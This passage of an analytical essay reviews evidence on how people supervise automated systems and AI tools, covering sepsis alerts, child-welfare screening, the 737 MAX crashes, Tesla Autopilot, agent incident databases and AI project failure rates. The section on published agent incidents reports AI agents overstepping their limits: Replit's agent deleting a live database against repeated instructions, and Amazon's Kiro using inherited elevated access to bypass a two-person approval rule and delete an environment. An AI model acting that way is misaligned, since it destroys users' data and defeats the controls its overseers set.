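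Once the models improve, the remaining problems are largely ones of design. Someone has to decide who receives an alert, what that person should do about it and how soon the software may repeat it. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a while after the first. They also found that catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily overwhelm its staff with alerts or miss most of its cases.

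Technical faults and design faults are hard to separate. Choosing to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised was a technical mistake, but asking a nurse when a warning would be useful might have exposed it, as might a careful statistician's review. In Thailand, Google could have trained the model on darker pictures, the clinics could have improved the lighting, or the programme could have changed what happened to patients whose pictures were rejected. All three changes address the same fault, and people tend to call it a technical fault or a design fault depending on which fix they prefer.

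Duke University Hospital took more care over how staff would use its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, which it introduced in its emergency department in 2018. Duke's developers planned this with clinicians from early on. Alerts appeared on a tablet watched by nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, so they did not interrupt the emergency doctors. The nurses reviewed the patient's chart and phoned the doctor if they were concerned.

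Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the system in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) and found that the nurses did a good deal of work that wasn't in the plan. They learned when a doctor would have time to talk, gathered details the doctor was likely to ask for, and found tactful ways to question a senior colleague's judgement. The system still produced false alarms, and it took a skilled, salaried nurse to deal with them before they reached the doctor.

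Comparing Duke and Epic cannot isolate the effect of human-centred design, because the two systems also differed in their models, their definitions of sepsis and their staffing. Duke also had no randomised comparison group. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, have since tested Duke's model in a community healthcare setting. Such a test can establish whether the predictions are accurate at another hospital, but staff there would still have to build the kind of working relationships that Elish and Watkins described.

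### What child-welfare workers knew

People who use an AI tool sometimes rely mainly on information the tool lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records about the people involved. Anna Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed screeners and their supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022).

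The screeners considered what the caller had actually alleged, which the model did not take into account. They also considered context, such as whether the caller might have a motive like a custody dispute. They knew that a long file could mean a dangerous home or merely a family that many people had reported. The model predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years, while the screeners were trying to work out whether the child was safe now. When a screener's judgment and the model's score conflict for that reason, neither is necessarily wrong, and training the screener to trust the model more would not help.

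The county had told workers little about how the model reached its scores, so they shared guesses with each other. Some also felt pressure not to override it too often. Their agreement with the score is therefore hard to interpret, because screeners might follow it because they believed it was right or to avoid a conversation with a supervisor.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, including Kawakami, estimated in 2022 that following the model alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. With the screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners' decisions were more accurate. Accuracy is hard to judge because removal from home is itself a decision by the authorities, and nobody learns what an investigation would have found in a case the county turned away.

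A software fault in the same county provided a rare test of human supervision in real work. For a time, the tool calculated some scores from faulty data and showed screeners the wrong number. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. This is more encouraging than the laboratory results, in which many students followed wrong advice that their own instruments contradicted. One likely reason is that screeners have to listen to the allegation as part of their job, so they already have grounds for doubting a strange score, whereas the students had to look for such grounds. The finding comes from a single agency with experienced staff, and it shows that supervision gave only partial protection against errors.

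### How people supervise agents as they gain experience

Observing users is slow, and software logs can cover far more of them. Anthropic analysed the logs of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it carry them out automatically. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions.

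Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they had not simply developed the complacency that older research predicts. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that is a move from level 5, where the agent waits for approval, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs the user.

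This may be a sensible adjustment, since people who face constant requests for permission tend to stop reading them closely. But part of the rise in interruptions could follow automatically from approving fewer actions individually. A person who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who has stopped doing so has to interrupt. People with 750 sessions also differ from newcomers in more than experience, since those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before, and those who stayed may give it different work.

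The more serious limitation is that logs show when users interrupted the agent, but not when they should have. An increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% would be good news if the agent went wrong in 10% of turns, but bad news if experienced users were giving it tasks on which it failed half the time. Logs from the programmers who missed most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would have looked normal, and more experience with agents had not noticeably helped those programmers.

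Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people believe that users supervise it well, so its interpretation of the figures deserves more caution than the figures themselves. It also reported that on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. That could be a valuable safeguard because it doesn't rely on the user's attention, but an agent can only ask about a problem it has detected. In some publicly reported failures, agents evidently hadn't detected the problem.

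### Whether people lose the skill

If people who use AI for months become worse at the task themselves, they may also become worse at checking the AI. The most widely discussed evidence of this deskilling in medicine comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

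Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to novices failing to learn.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed when the centres introduced AI. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

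The results with AI are a further reason for doubt, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference is small enough to be chance, but if the AI helps, as randomised trials of such systems have generally found, one would expect the rate to have risen. Something that lowered detection in every examination, such as heavier workloads or healthier patients, would explain both results at least as well as lost skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, although doctors could quickly lose the habit of searching the screen for themselves. The study justifies concern and a better-controlled repetition, but it does not establish how much skill the doctors lost, if any.

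Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, describes an experiment on learning by Shang Wu and colleagues in which 124 people solved logic puzzles without help, then with optional help, and then without it again. Everyone improved, but those who used the help improved less. Those who thought longer about a puzzle before asking improved more, but how often they asked made no difference. Participants chose how long to think, so the more motivated ones may have both thought longer and learned more. The "AI" was an answer key that revealed the correct position of one piece at a time. It was never wrong, so the experiment cannot show what happens to people's ability to catch mistakes.

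Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist and one of the best-known advocates of user-centred design, thinks that most research of this type tests people under the wrong condition. In what he calls the "confiscation study", researchers give people a tool, take it away and report that they do worse. He objects that people outside the laboratory keep the tool. He thinks researchers should measure how well people direct and correct AI, which they cannot do once they have removed it.

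He is right about a lot of office work. If translators will always have software available, it matters little if they get slower without it. The objection is weaker in medicine, where tools are sometimes unavailable. The Thai clinics lost their internet connection, and the Polish doctors normally did nearly half their examinations without AI.

Correcting an AI often requires the same skill as doing the task. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists best able to overrule wrong suggestions were the most experienced, who had learned to read scans without AI suggestions. Nielsen's comparison with calculators raises the same difficulty. He says that people no longer need to add long columns of figures but do need to spot the wrong line in a budget, and it is unclear how much arithmetic someone must have done to notice it. A study could meet his objection by leaving the AI switched on, planting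 errors in its output, and comparing how many people catch before and after a year of using it.

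## Accident investigations and incident records

Researchers who visit a clinic for a few months will probably see delays and false alarms, but not a disaster. Accident investigators start with a disaster and work backwards. They may have a second-by-second recording of what the machine did and what the crew said, along with maintenance logs and the manufacturer's design documents. Students in a simulation may not try hard, but the people involved in an accident often had their own lives at stake.

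An investigation has no comparison group, however, and investigators usually know little about the occasions when people handled the same fault safely. Naming a cause also means judging what would have happened without it. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the crash of Lion Air flight 610. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) defines a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The report lists nine such factors in chronological order and does not rank them.

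### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI in the usual sense, but Boeing relied on pilots to correct its errors, much as many makers of AI tools rely on their users.

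Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right-hand one. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controllers' radar got its figure from the aircraft, so their answer could not show which display was right.

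Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column and used an electric switch to return the stabiliser towards its earlier position. But using the switch also reset MCAS, which could start again five seconds later. It did so more than 20 times in about six minutes. Meanwhile the first officer struggled to find the right checklist, and air traffic control gave the crew eight instructions to change heading.

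The captain then handed over the controls without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer answered one eight-second push from MCAS with a one-second correction. Within about a minute the aircraft was diving, and the force on his column had reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that US rules allow. All 189 people on board died.

Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 pulled back on the column in less than two. But Boeing also expected pilots to trim away all the extra force or, if the movement continued, to recognise a runaway stabiliser and cut its electric power, and the crew did neither consistently.

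A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They cut the power after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations of MCAS, then flew on safely to Jakarta. Accident investigators seldom get so close a comparison, but the two crews' circumstances differed. The earlier captain had discussed the aircraft's recent problems with an engineer, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned him that the aircraft was diving.

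*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, helps explain why Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the shaking column and conflicting displays that a bad sensor also produces. The test pilots therefore had one problem to recognise instead of several. A real MCAS failure also didn't look much like a runaway stabiliser, because MCAS kept stopping and starting while a runaway stabiliser moves continuously. KNKT adds that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

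This assumption about people also justified the single sensor. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it classed an unwanted activation as "major", the second mildest of four categories. A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the sensor failed about once in a million hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too often for a hazardous one.

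That estimate is unreliable because it comes from one failure in a young fleet of about 250 aircraft. Boeing's records for all 737s show 25 stick-shaker warnings around take-off, mostly from failures of these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, which is right on the limit. The better argument is that the failure of one sensor should not be enough to cause a hazardous failure, and Boeing would have had to confront this if it had treated pilots as fallible. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

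During development, Boeing also increased the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations could then move the stabiliser to its limit. KNKT found that Boeing never simulated a fault with the larger movement, although the NTSB says that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change.

MCAS was not in the pilots' manual because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed. Boeing reasoned that it ran in the background and that existing procedures covered any failure. KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. That is plausible, but a second accident suggests that information alone was not enough. In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, describing the effects of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to cut the stabiliser's power and leave it off. Four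 months later a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave a false reading. The crew apparently cut the power but had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. They then seem to have restored the power, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

Many things besides the design went wrong on flight 610:

| Kind of fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| Design | MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly. A message that the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft. |
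| Component | The replacement sensor gave a false reading, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. |
| Maintenance | The engineer who fitted the sensor did not record the test values. The previous crew did not report the shaking column or that they had cut the stabiliser's power. |
| Training | Pilots learned nothing about MCAS. The first officer's known difficulties with checklists and handling had persisted despite extra practice. |
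| Management | Lion Air's safety office did not process a report about the previous flight until the next working day. The FAA did not supervise Boeing's safety documents closely enough. |

Correcting any one of several of these faults might have prevented the Lion Air crash, so everyone involved can truthfully point to someone else's mistake. The Ethiopian accident helps to separate the contributions of these faults. It involved a different airline, crew and sensor, but the same design and much the same gap in what Boeing had originally told pilots. It is therefore hard to attribute both crashes mainly to Lion Air's maintenance or to one weak first officer.

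Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can overcome by pulling on the column. Testing ordinary crews with all the alarms sounding, as human-centred design would require, could well have exposed the need for such limits. But comparing two sensors is ordinary engineering, which Boeing could have done without studying pilots.

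### A driver supervising Tesla's Autopilot

A Tesla driver died in Florida in May 2016 when a lorry turned across the highway. He was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went underneath the lorry. Nothing in the car had broken, but Tesla had not designed Autopilot to deal reliably with crossing traffic. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and be ready to take over.

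According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, about 1%. The car gave him seven visual warnings and six audible ones. He had used the system regularly for months and had posted videos praising it, which fits the usual account of automation complacency.

The car measured force on the steering wheel and warned the driver when it had detected none for a while. A driver could clear the warning with a brief touch and let go again. Hand position is also a poor guide to attention, since people can read while holding the wheel or watch the road with their hands in their lap. The 25 seconds therefore do not prove that this driver was looking away, although his failure to brake suggests it.

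Federal investigators concluded in 2017 that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had been inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. They also found that Tesla's design had contributed, because it let him stay disengaged for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own instructions advised against. This division of responsibility seems fair, because Tesla expected constant supervision, but its car could barely detect whether anyone was supervising and kept driving when the evidence suggested that nobody was. The investigation does not show how many other drivers ignored as many warnings without crashing.

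### Twenty-six aircraft events

Reviewing many accidents together can show whether the same problems recur. In 2024 the human factors specialist Mica Endsley classified the problems in 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents from a list Gawron published in 2019. By her reading, the crew had lost situation awareness or were out of touch with what the automation was controlling in 58% of them (about 15 events). Crews were confused about what the automation was doing in 27% (about 7) and had trouble getting it to do what they wanted in 36% (about 9). The percentages add up to more than 100% because some events had several problems.

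Endsley also classified the events by the causes of these difficulties. In 61% of the events, the automation had complex logic that did not perform as expected or did not suit the situation. In 38%, someone had selected the wrong mode or switched the system off by accident. Only 8% involved false inputs of the kind that triggered MCAS.

The categories are hard to separate. A pilot who is confused about what the autopilot is doing has, almost by definition, poor awareness of the situation, so the 58% and 27% figures depend partly on how Endsley classified such cases. With only 26 events, reclassifying one changes a percentage by about four points.

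Endsley used the list to answer the finding that higher automation did no extra harm among nuclear plant crews. She argued that experienced operators in complex settings have lost touch with automation in real accidents, so the problem cannot be an artefact of using student volunteers. She is right about that, but a list of accidents cannot establish her broader claim that such failures become more likely as automation increases.

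### Published incidents with AI agents

Most failures of AI agents have no flight recorder or official investigation, and the public learns about them mainly from the news. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Canwen Wang and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for patterns in these reports. They began with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of 98 products, a tag for agents, and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked these against the linked sources and kept 695, rejecting 255 that involved no agent, no actual failure, or no problem in the interaction with people.

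The researchers also checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that sample is typical, the two collections contained about 230 more, so the search found roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents.

The researchers described what had broken down in 200 incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, which left 12 kinds of failure. Two of the researchers then coded 139 incidents separately and agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 kinds.

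Of the 695 incidents, 453 were classed as low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system leads and the user delegates, approves or watches. The low-autonomy group includes many chatbots and voice assistants, which most people would not call agents. An incident could involve more than one kind of failure, so the totals for each kind of failure add up to more than 695.

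| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acted beyond the request | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| Users didn't know it was an AI, or what role it had | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 | 81 |
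| Users saw the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Its behaviour drifted over repeated use | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Users became dependent on it | 49 | 5 | 54 |
| Permission for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody could properly undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Users couldn't see what it was doing | 19 | 19 | 38 |

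The largest category covers both trivial and serious cases. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The second-largest category includes newspaper articles that ChatGPT invented and attributed to real reporters.

These counts describe published reports, not how often each failure occurs, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the differences between them. News outlets are more likely to report a deleted database than a wrong date in a summary. Companies rarely announce mistakes they catch themselves, and errors that nobody notices are never recorded. There may be many unnoticed errors, since programmers in a controlled experiment missed most of a coding agent's silent defects.

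The AI acted beyond the request in 38% of incidents at each level of autonomy. People saw the problem too late in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents but only 1% of the others. The second result is plausible even from a biased sample, because someone who is absent while the work happens will find out about problems later.

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the company's founder had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The model failed to follow the instruction, and nothing in the design enforced it. Researchers point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only another request, which the agent may not follow. Removing the agent's permission to delete anything would have blocked the deletion. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had acted without permission. That statement is much weaker evidence of what happened than a flight recording, because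 a language model generates such an explanation in the same way as any other text.

Management was more at fault when Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro, which had been given a bug to fix, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that rule. It then deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent, so no improvement to its interface could have helped them intervene.

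The researchers conclude that such failures depend on how people deploy an agent as well as on the underlying model, and that lowering its autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than whether one occurs. The cases make the first conclusion convincing, although the study never observed the same model doing the same task while deployed in two different ways. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because finding all 12 kinds of failure at both high and low autonomy does not show that failures are equally common or harmful at both. The researchers acknowledge that they built their categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents, and that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent, so some differences may come from newer systems.

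Both collections would be more useful if they recorded how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to stop for approval, and whether anyone could reverse the result.

### Hindsight and blame

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, makes cutting power to the stabiliser look like the obvious response on flight 610. Readers already know that the stabiliser was the problem. The crew had a shaking control column, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and a nose that kept dropping, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that one sensor was causing all of this.

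Hindsight can be unfair to designers as well. KNKT found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, even though relying on one sensor now looks reckless. NTSB was concerned that manufacturers might have made similar assumptions about other aircraft. If they did, nothing has happened on most of those aircraft to prompt anyone to check the assumptions.

Blaming the user by default leaves a bad design in place for the next user, but an investigation that focuses too heavily on design can miss other causes. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* describes an argument over the Ethiopian investigation, which focused on Boeing. The French agency BEA wrote that the crew's "inadequate actions" had played a role, particularly before MCAS first activated. BEA and its American counterpart also suggested that the airline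 had not adequately trained its pilots in Boeing's recommended response. John Lauber, a former US accident investigator who later worked on safety for Delta and Airbus, warned that ignoring the other factors meant missing important lessons.

The American agency, the NTSB, did not clear the pilots in 2019 either. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of crews and what these crews faced, but the agency said its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

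The same event can often be classified as either a human error or a design fault. Endsley criticises a rival classification for listing cases where someone accidentally switches off automation as human slips, when a poor interface may have caused them. The complaint is reasonable, but a determined critic can trace almost any human error to something a designer might have changed. If every error counts as a design fault, we can no longer use accidents to judge whether design is the problem.

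It is more useful to ask whether other competent people would have done the same. The NTSB compared the two flights that crashed with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely, and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. That is good evidence against the assumption, even if better flying could have saved one of the aircraft. No such comparison exists for the database that Replit's agent deleted, because nobody has counted the people who gave an agent the same access and instruction and lost nothing.

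## Surveys and interviews about why AI projects fail

Incident databases leave out the projects that went well, so finding out how often AI projects fail means asking the organisations that ran them. Two well-known answers are that more than 80% fail, which people usually credit to the research institute RAND, and that 95% fail, which they usually credit to MIT. But RAND did not measure the 80%, and most of the organisations in the 95% had never tried the kind of tool in question. Reliable figures that high would support the argument for human-centred design, because they would suggest that organisations are getting something basic wrong.

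### RAND's 80%

The lower figure spread through RAND's 2024 report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, RAND was citing other research. RAND itself interviewed 65 people with experience of building AI about why projects fail. It did not count projects, so the interviews could not produce a failure rate.

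Two years earlier, Kahn (2022) had reported similar figures in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, writing that business leaders in recent surveys put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. He did not name the surveys or explain what the leaders had counted as a failure. His article was about Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells AI software and promises that customers who see no benefit within 30 days don't have to pay. Aible stands to gain if customers believe that most other AI projects fail.

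ITPro adds that 80% is twice the failure rate of other technology projects, which would mean that about 40% of those fail. The comparison is valid only if both figures use the same standard for failure. A high rate also may not be bad news. A company that spends a week on each of ten ideas, drops eight and keeps two has an 80% failure rate and may be pleased with the result.

### MIT's 95%

The higher figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They produced it with Project NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for networks of AI agents. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives. The table gives the shares of organisations they reported, and its last row is calculated from the two above it.

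| | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of pilots | 80% | 25% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the 5%, including the 80% that had never piloted a task-specific tool. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) compared calling the 95% a failure rate to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date. Challapally and colleagues make the same mistake as journalists when they call it a failure rate. They also write in their summary that 95% of organisations get "zero return", which is a different claim.

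The study uses two definitions of success. Under one, a tool succeeded if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained gain in productivity or profit. Under the other, it had to be in use beyond the pilot phase, with measurable targets. The study measured returns six months after the pilot, which it acknowledges may be too soon for complex systems. A useful tool that had not yet made a marked difference would therefore fall outside the 5%, so a success rate of 25% does not mean that 75% of pilots failed.

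Wiblin, by contrast, overstates success when he concludes that a quarter of custom AI tools rapidly turn a profit. An executive's remark about productivity was enough for a tool to count as a success, and the figures come from interviews rather than company accounts. He is right that the sample is tiny. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations, about ten had run a pilot and about three had succeeded. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

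Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with the 25%. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33%. They may have used a looser definition of success here, or these may not be success rates, because a table in the report gives nearly the same percentages as shares of all deployments.

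Wiblin also points out that all four authors were developing or selling AI agent systems. Their report concludes that current tools fail because they don't learn or remember, recommends agents that do, and names NANDA as part of the solution. The diagnosis may still be right, but the sample is too small to support it.

### Counting projects and counting organisations

The best figure from 2026 comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), which surveyed 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations in November and December 2025. They reported that 28% of AI use cases fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% failed outright. The other 52% did neither, so the failure rate is 20% or 72% depending on whether one counts them as failures.

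Gartner's sample is far larger than NANDA's, and its headline figure counts uses of AI rather than organisations. This matters a great deal. In the same survey, 57% of leaders reported at least one failure and 77% reported at least one success. Suppose each leader had *n* use cases, and each one independently had a 20% chance of failing. The share of leaders with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

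If each leader had four use cases, each with a 20% chance of failing outright, 59% of leaders would see at least one failure. The same calculation with a 28% chance of success gives 73% of leaders with at least one success. Both figures are close to what Gartner reported. Most IT leaders can therefore have seen AI fail even if four in five AI projects do not fail outright.

Vendors' surveys often count organisations rather than projects, so a firm that dropped one project out of twenty counts the same as a firm that dropped all of them. One example is *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) from SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting business systems.

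Gartner's figure has its own weaknesses. The respondents all ran IT departments, so the figure may not hold for a hospital ward or a sales team. They judged success against their own expectations, so a useful tool could count as a disappointment if somebody had promised too much. Gartner also sells advice to the same people. TechInformed noted that another Gartner release, on returns from AI spending, did not define the minimum for a "positive return".

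Figures like these also go out of date quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at large organisations reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents and found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Organisations that have not scaled AI may have failed at it or only recently started.

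### What people blame

Healthcare studies have examined the causes of failure more carefully than most business surveys. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 studies of AI tools that read medical images in real clinical work. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026) reports on four focus groups with a total of 21 people. It also summarises two earlier reviews, by Ahmed and colleagues and by Nair and colleagues, which came to rather different conclusions.

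| Source | Does it name poor fit with the work? | Other causes or concerns |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's interviews | Yes, including models built for the wrong problem | Data, infrastructure, fascination with new technology, problems too hard for AI |
| Challapally and colleagues | Yes | Unwillingness to adopt new tools, output quality, poor user experience, weak executive support |
| Gartner's IT leaders | Yes | Unrealistic expectations, skills, data |
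| Wenderott and colleagues | Yes, as one of 12 dimensions | How users evaluate the AI, among others |
| Nair and colleagues | Yes | Leadership, finance, legal issues, training, data, maintenance |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Not as a main barrier | Ethics, technology, liability and regulation, workforce, patient safety |
| Pruski and colleagues | Not as a main theme | Privacy, errors and bias, consent, trust, human contact |

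Poor fit appears in five of the seven rows, always alongside several other causes. Data quality or availability appears in three. Law and liability come up only in healthcare, and Challapally and colleagues say that regulation was not the main obstacle for the businesses they studied. So there is fairly broad support for the claim that neglect of users and their work is a common cause of failure, but not for the claim that it is the main cause.

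"Fit" also covers quite different problems. ITPro gives an example from RAND in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price that brings in the most profit, but data scientists who don't know this may build a model that finds the price that sells the most items. A study of the work, which is where human-centred design starts, could well catch this, but so could a good conversation between two managers. RAND's interviewees also described teams using machine learning where a few if-then rules would have been enough, and models that ran in testing but didn't work with the company's live systems.

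The imaging review is the most systematic of these sources, but its evidence is poor. Of the 37 non-randomised studies, Wenderott and colleagues rated 24 at serious risk of bias, eight at critical risk and only one at low risk. Nearly half of the 38 studies reported a potentially relevant conflict of interest. Most did not directly report what had helped or hindered the AI, so the reviewers had to infer it from passages written for other purposes. They also excluded ten studies that described no barrier or facilitator. This is sensible for compiling a list of barriers, but it means the review can't show how common they are.

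Twenty of their 37 themes appeared as a barrier in some places and a help in others, which may be their most useful result. If fit with the workflow is one of these themes, a tool can fit one hospital but not another, as happened in the eye-screening programmes in Thailand and New Zealand.

The Welsh participants were talking about AI they might encounter in future, not about projects that had failed. Only six of the 21 were healthcare professionals. The other 15 were sixth-form students, retired people and other members of the public, who were unlikely to complain about a badly placed alert on a doctor's screen. They wanted privacy, human oversight and contact with a person, which a tool could fail to provide even if it fitted a clinic's routine perfectly.

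### The answer depends on whom one asks

In *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries*, Mallon, Lippert and Pilot (2025) looked for the same themes in 16 published papers and in interviews with nine experts. Their results show how much the choice of source matters. The counts below come from their list of which themes appeared where.

| Theme | Papers (of 16) | Experts (of 9) |
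|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 7 |
| Resources | 10 | 7 |
| Human factors | 5 | 8 |
| Local context | 3 | 6 |

Human factors came up in under a third of the papers and in all but one of the interviews. All but one of the papers were retrospective, and researchers who test a model on old records don't see ambulance crews use it, so they have little chance to learn about such problems. The experts interviewed had worked with or alongside these tools, and the interviewer asked them about limitations and pitfalls. Someone who read only the papers would conclude that the main difficulties are data and money, though the interviews alone might lead them to put human factors first.

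The same thing happened to Nair and colleagues. Ethics emerged as a major barrier in Pruski and colleagues' interviews but not in their literature review.

RAND's interviews need the same caution. As Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* explains, most of the interviewees were engineers who did not manage anyone, so their answers may lean towards blaming leaders. Executives might have blamed engineers. RAND also did not set out to interview the intended users of the finished tools, who would know best whether anyone had consulted them.

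### Inside the teams that build AI

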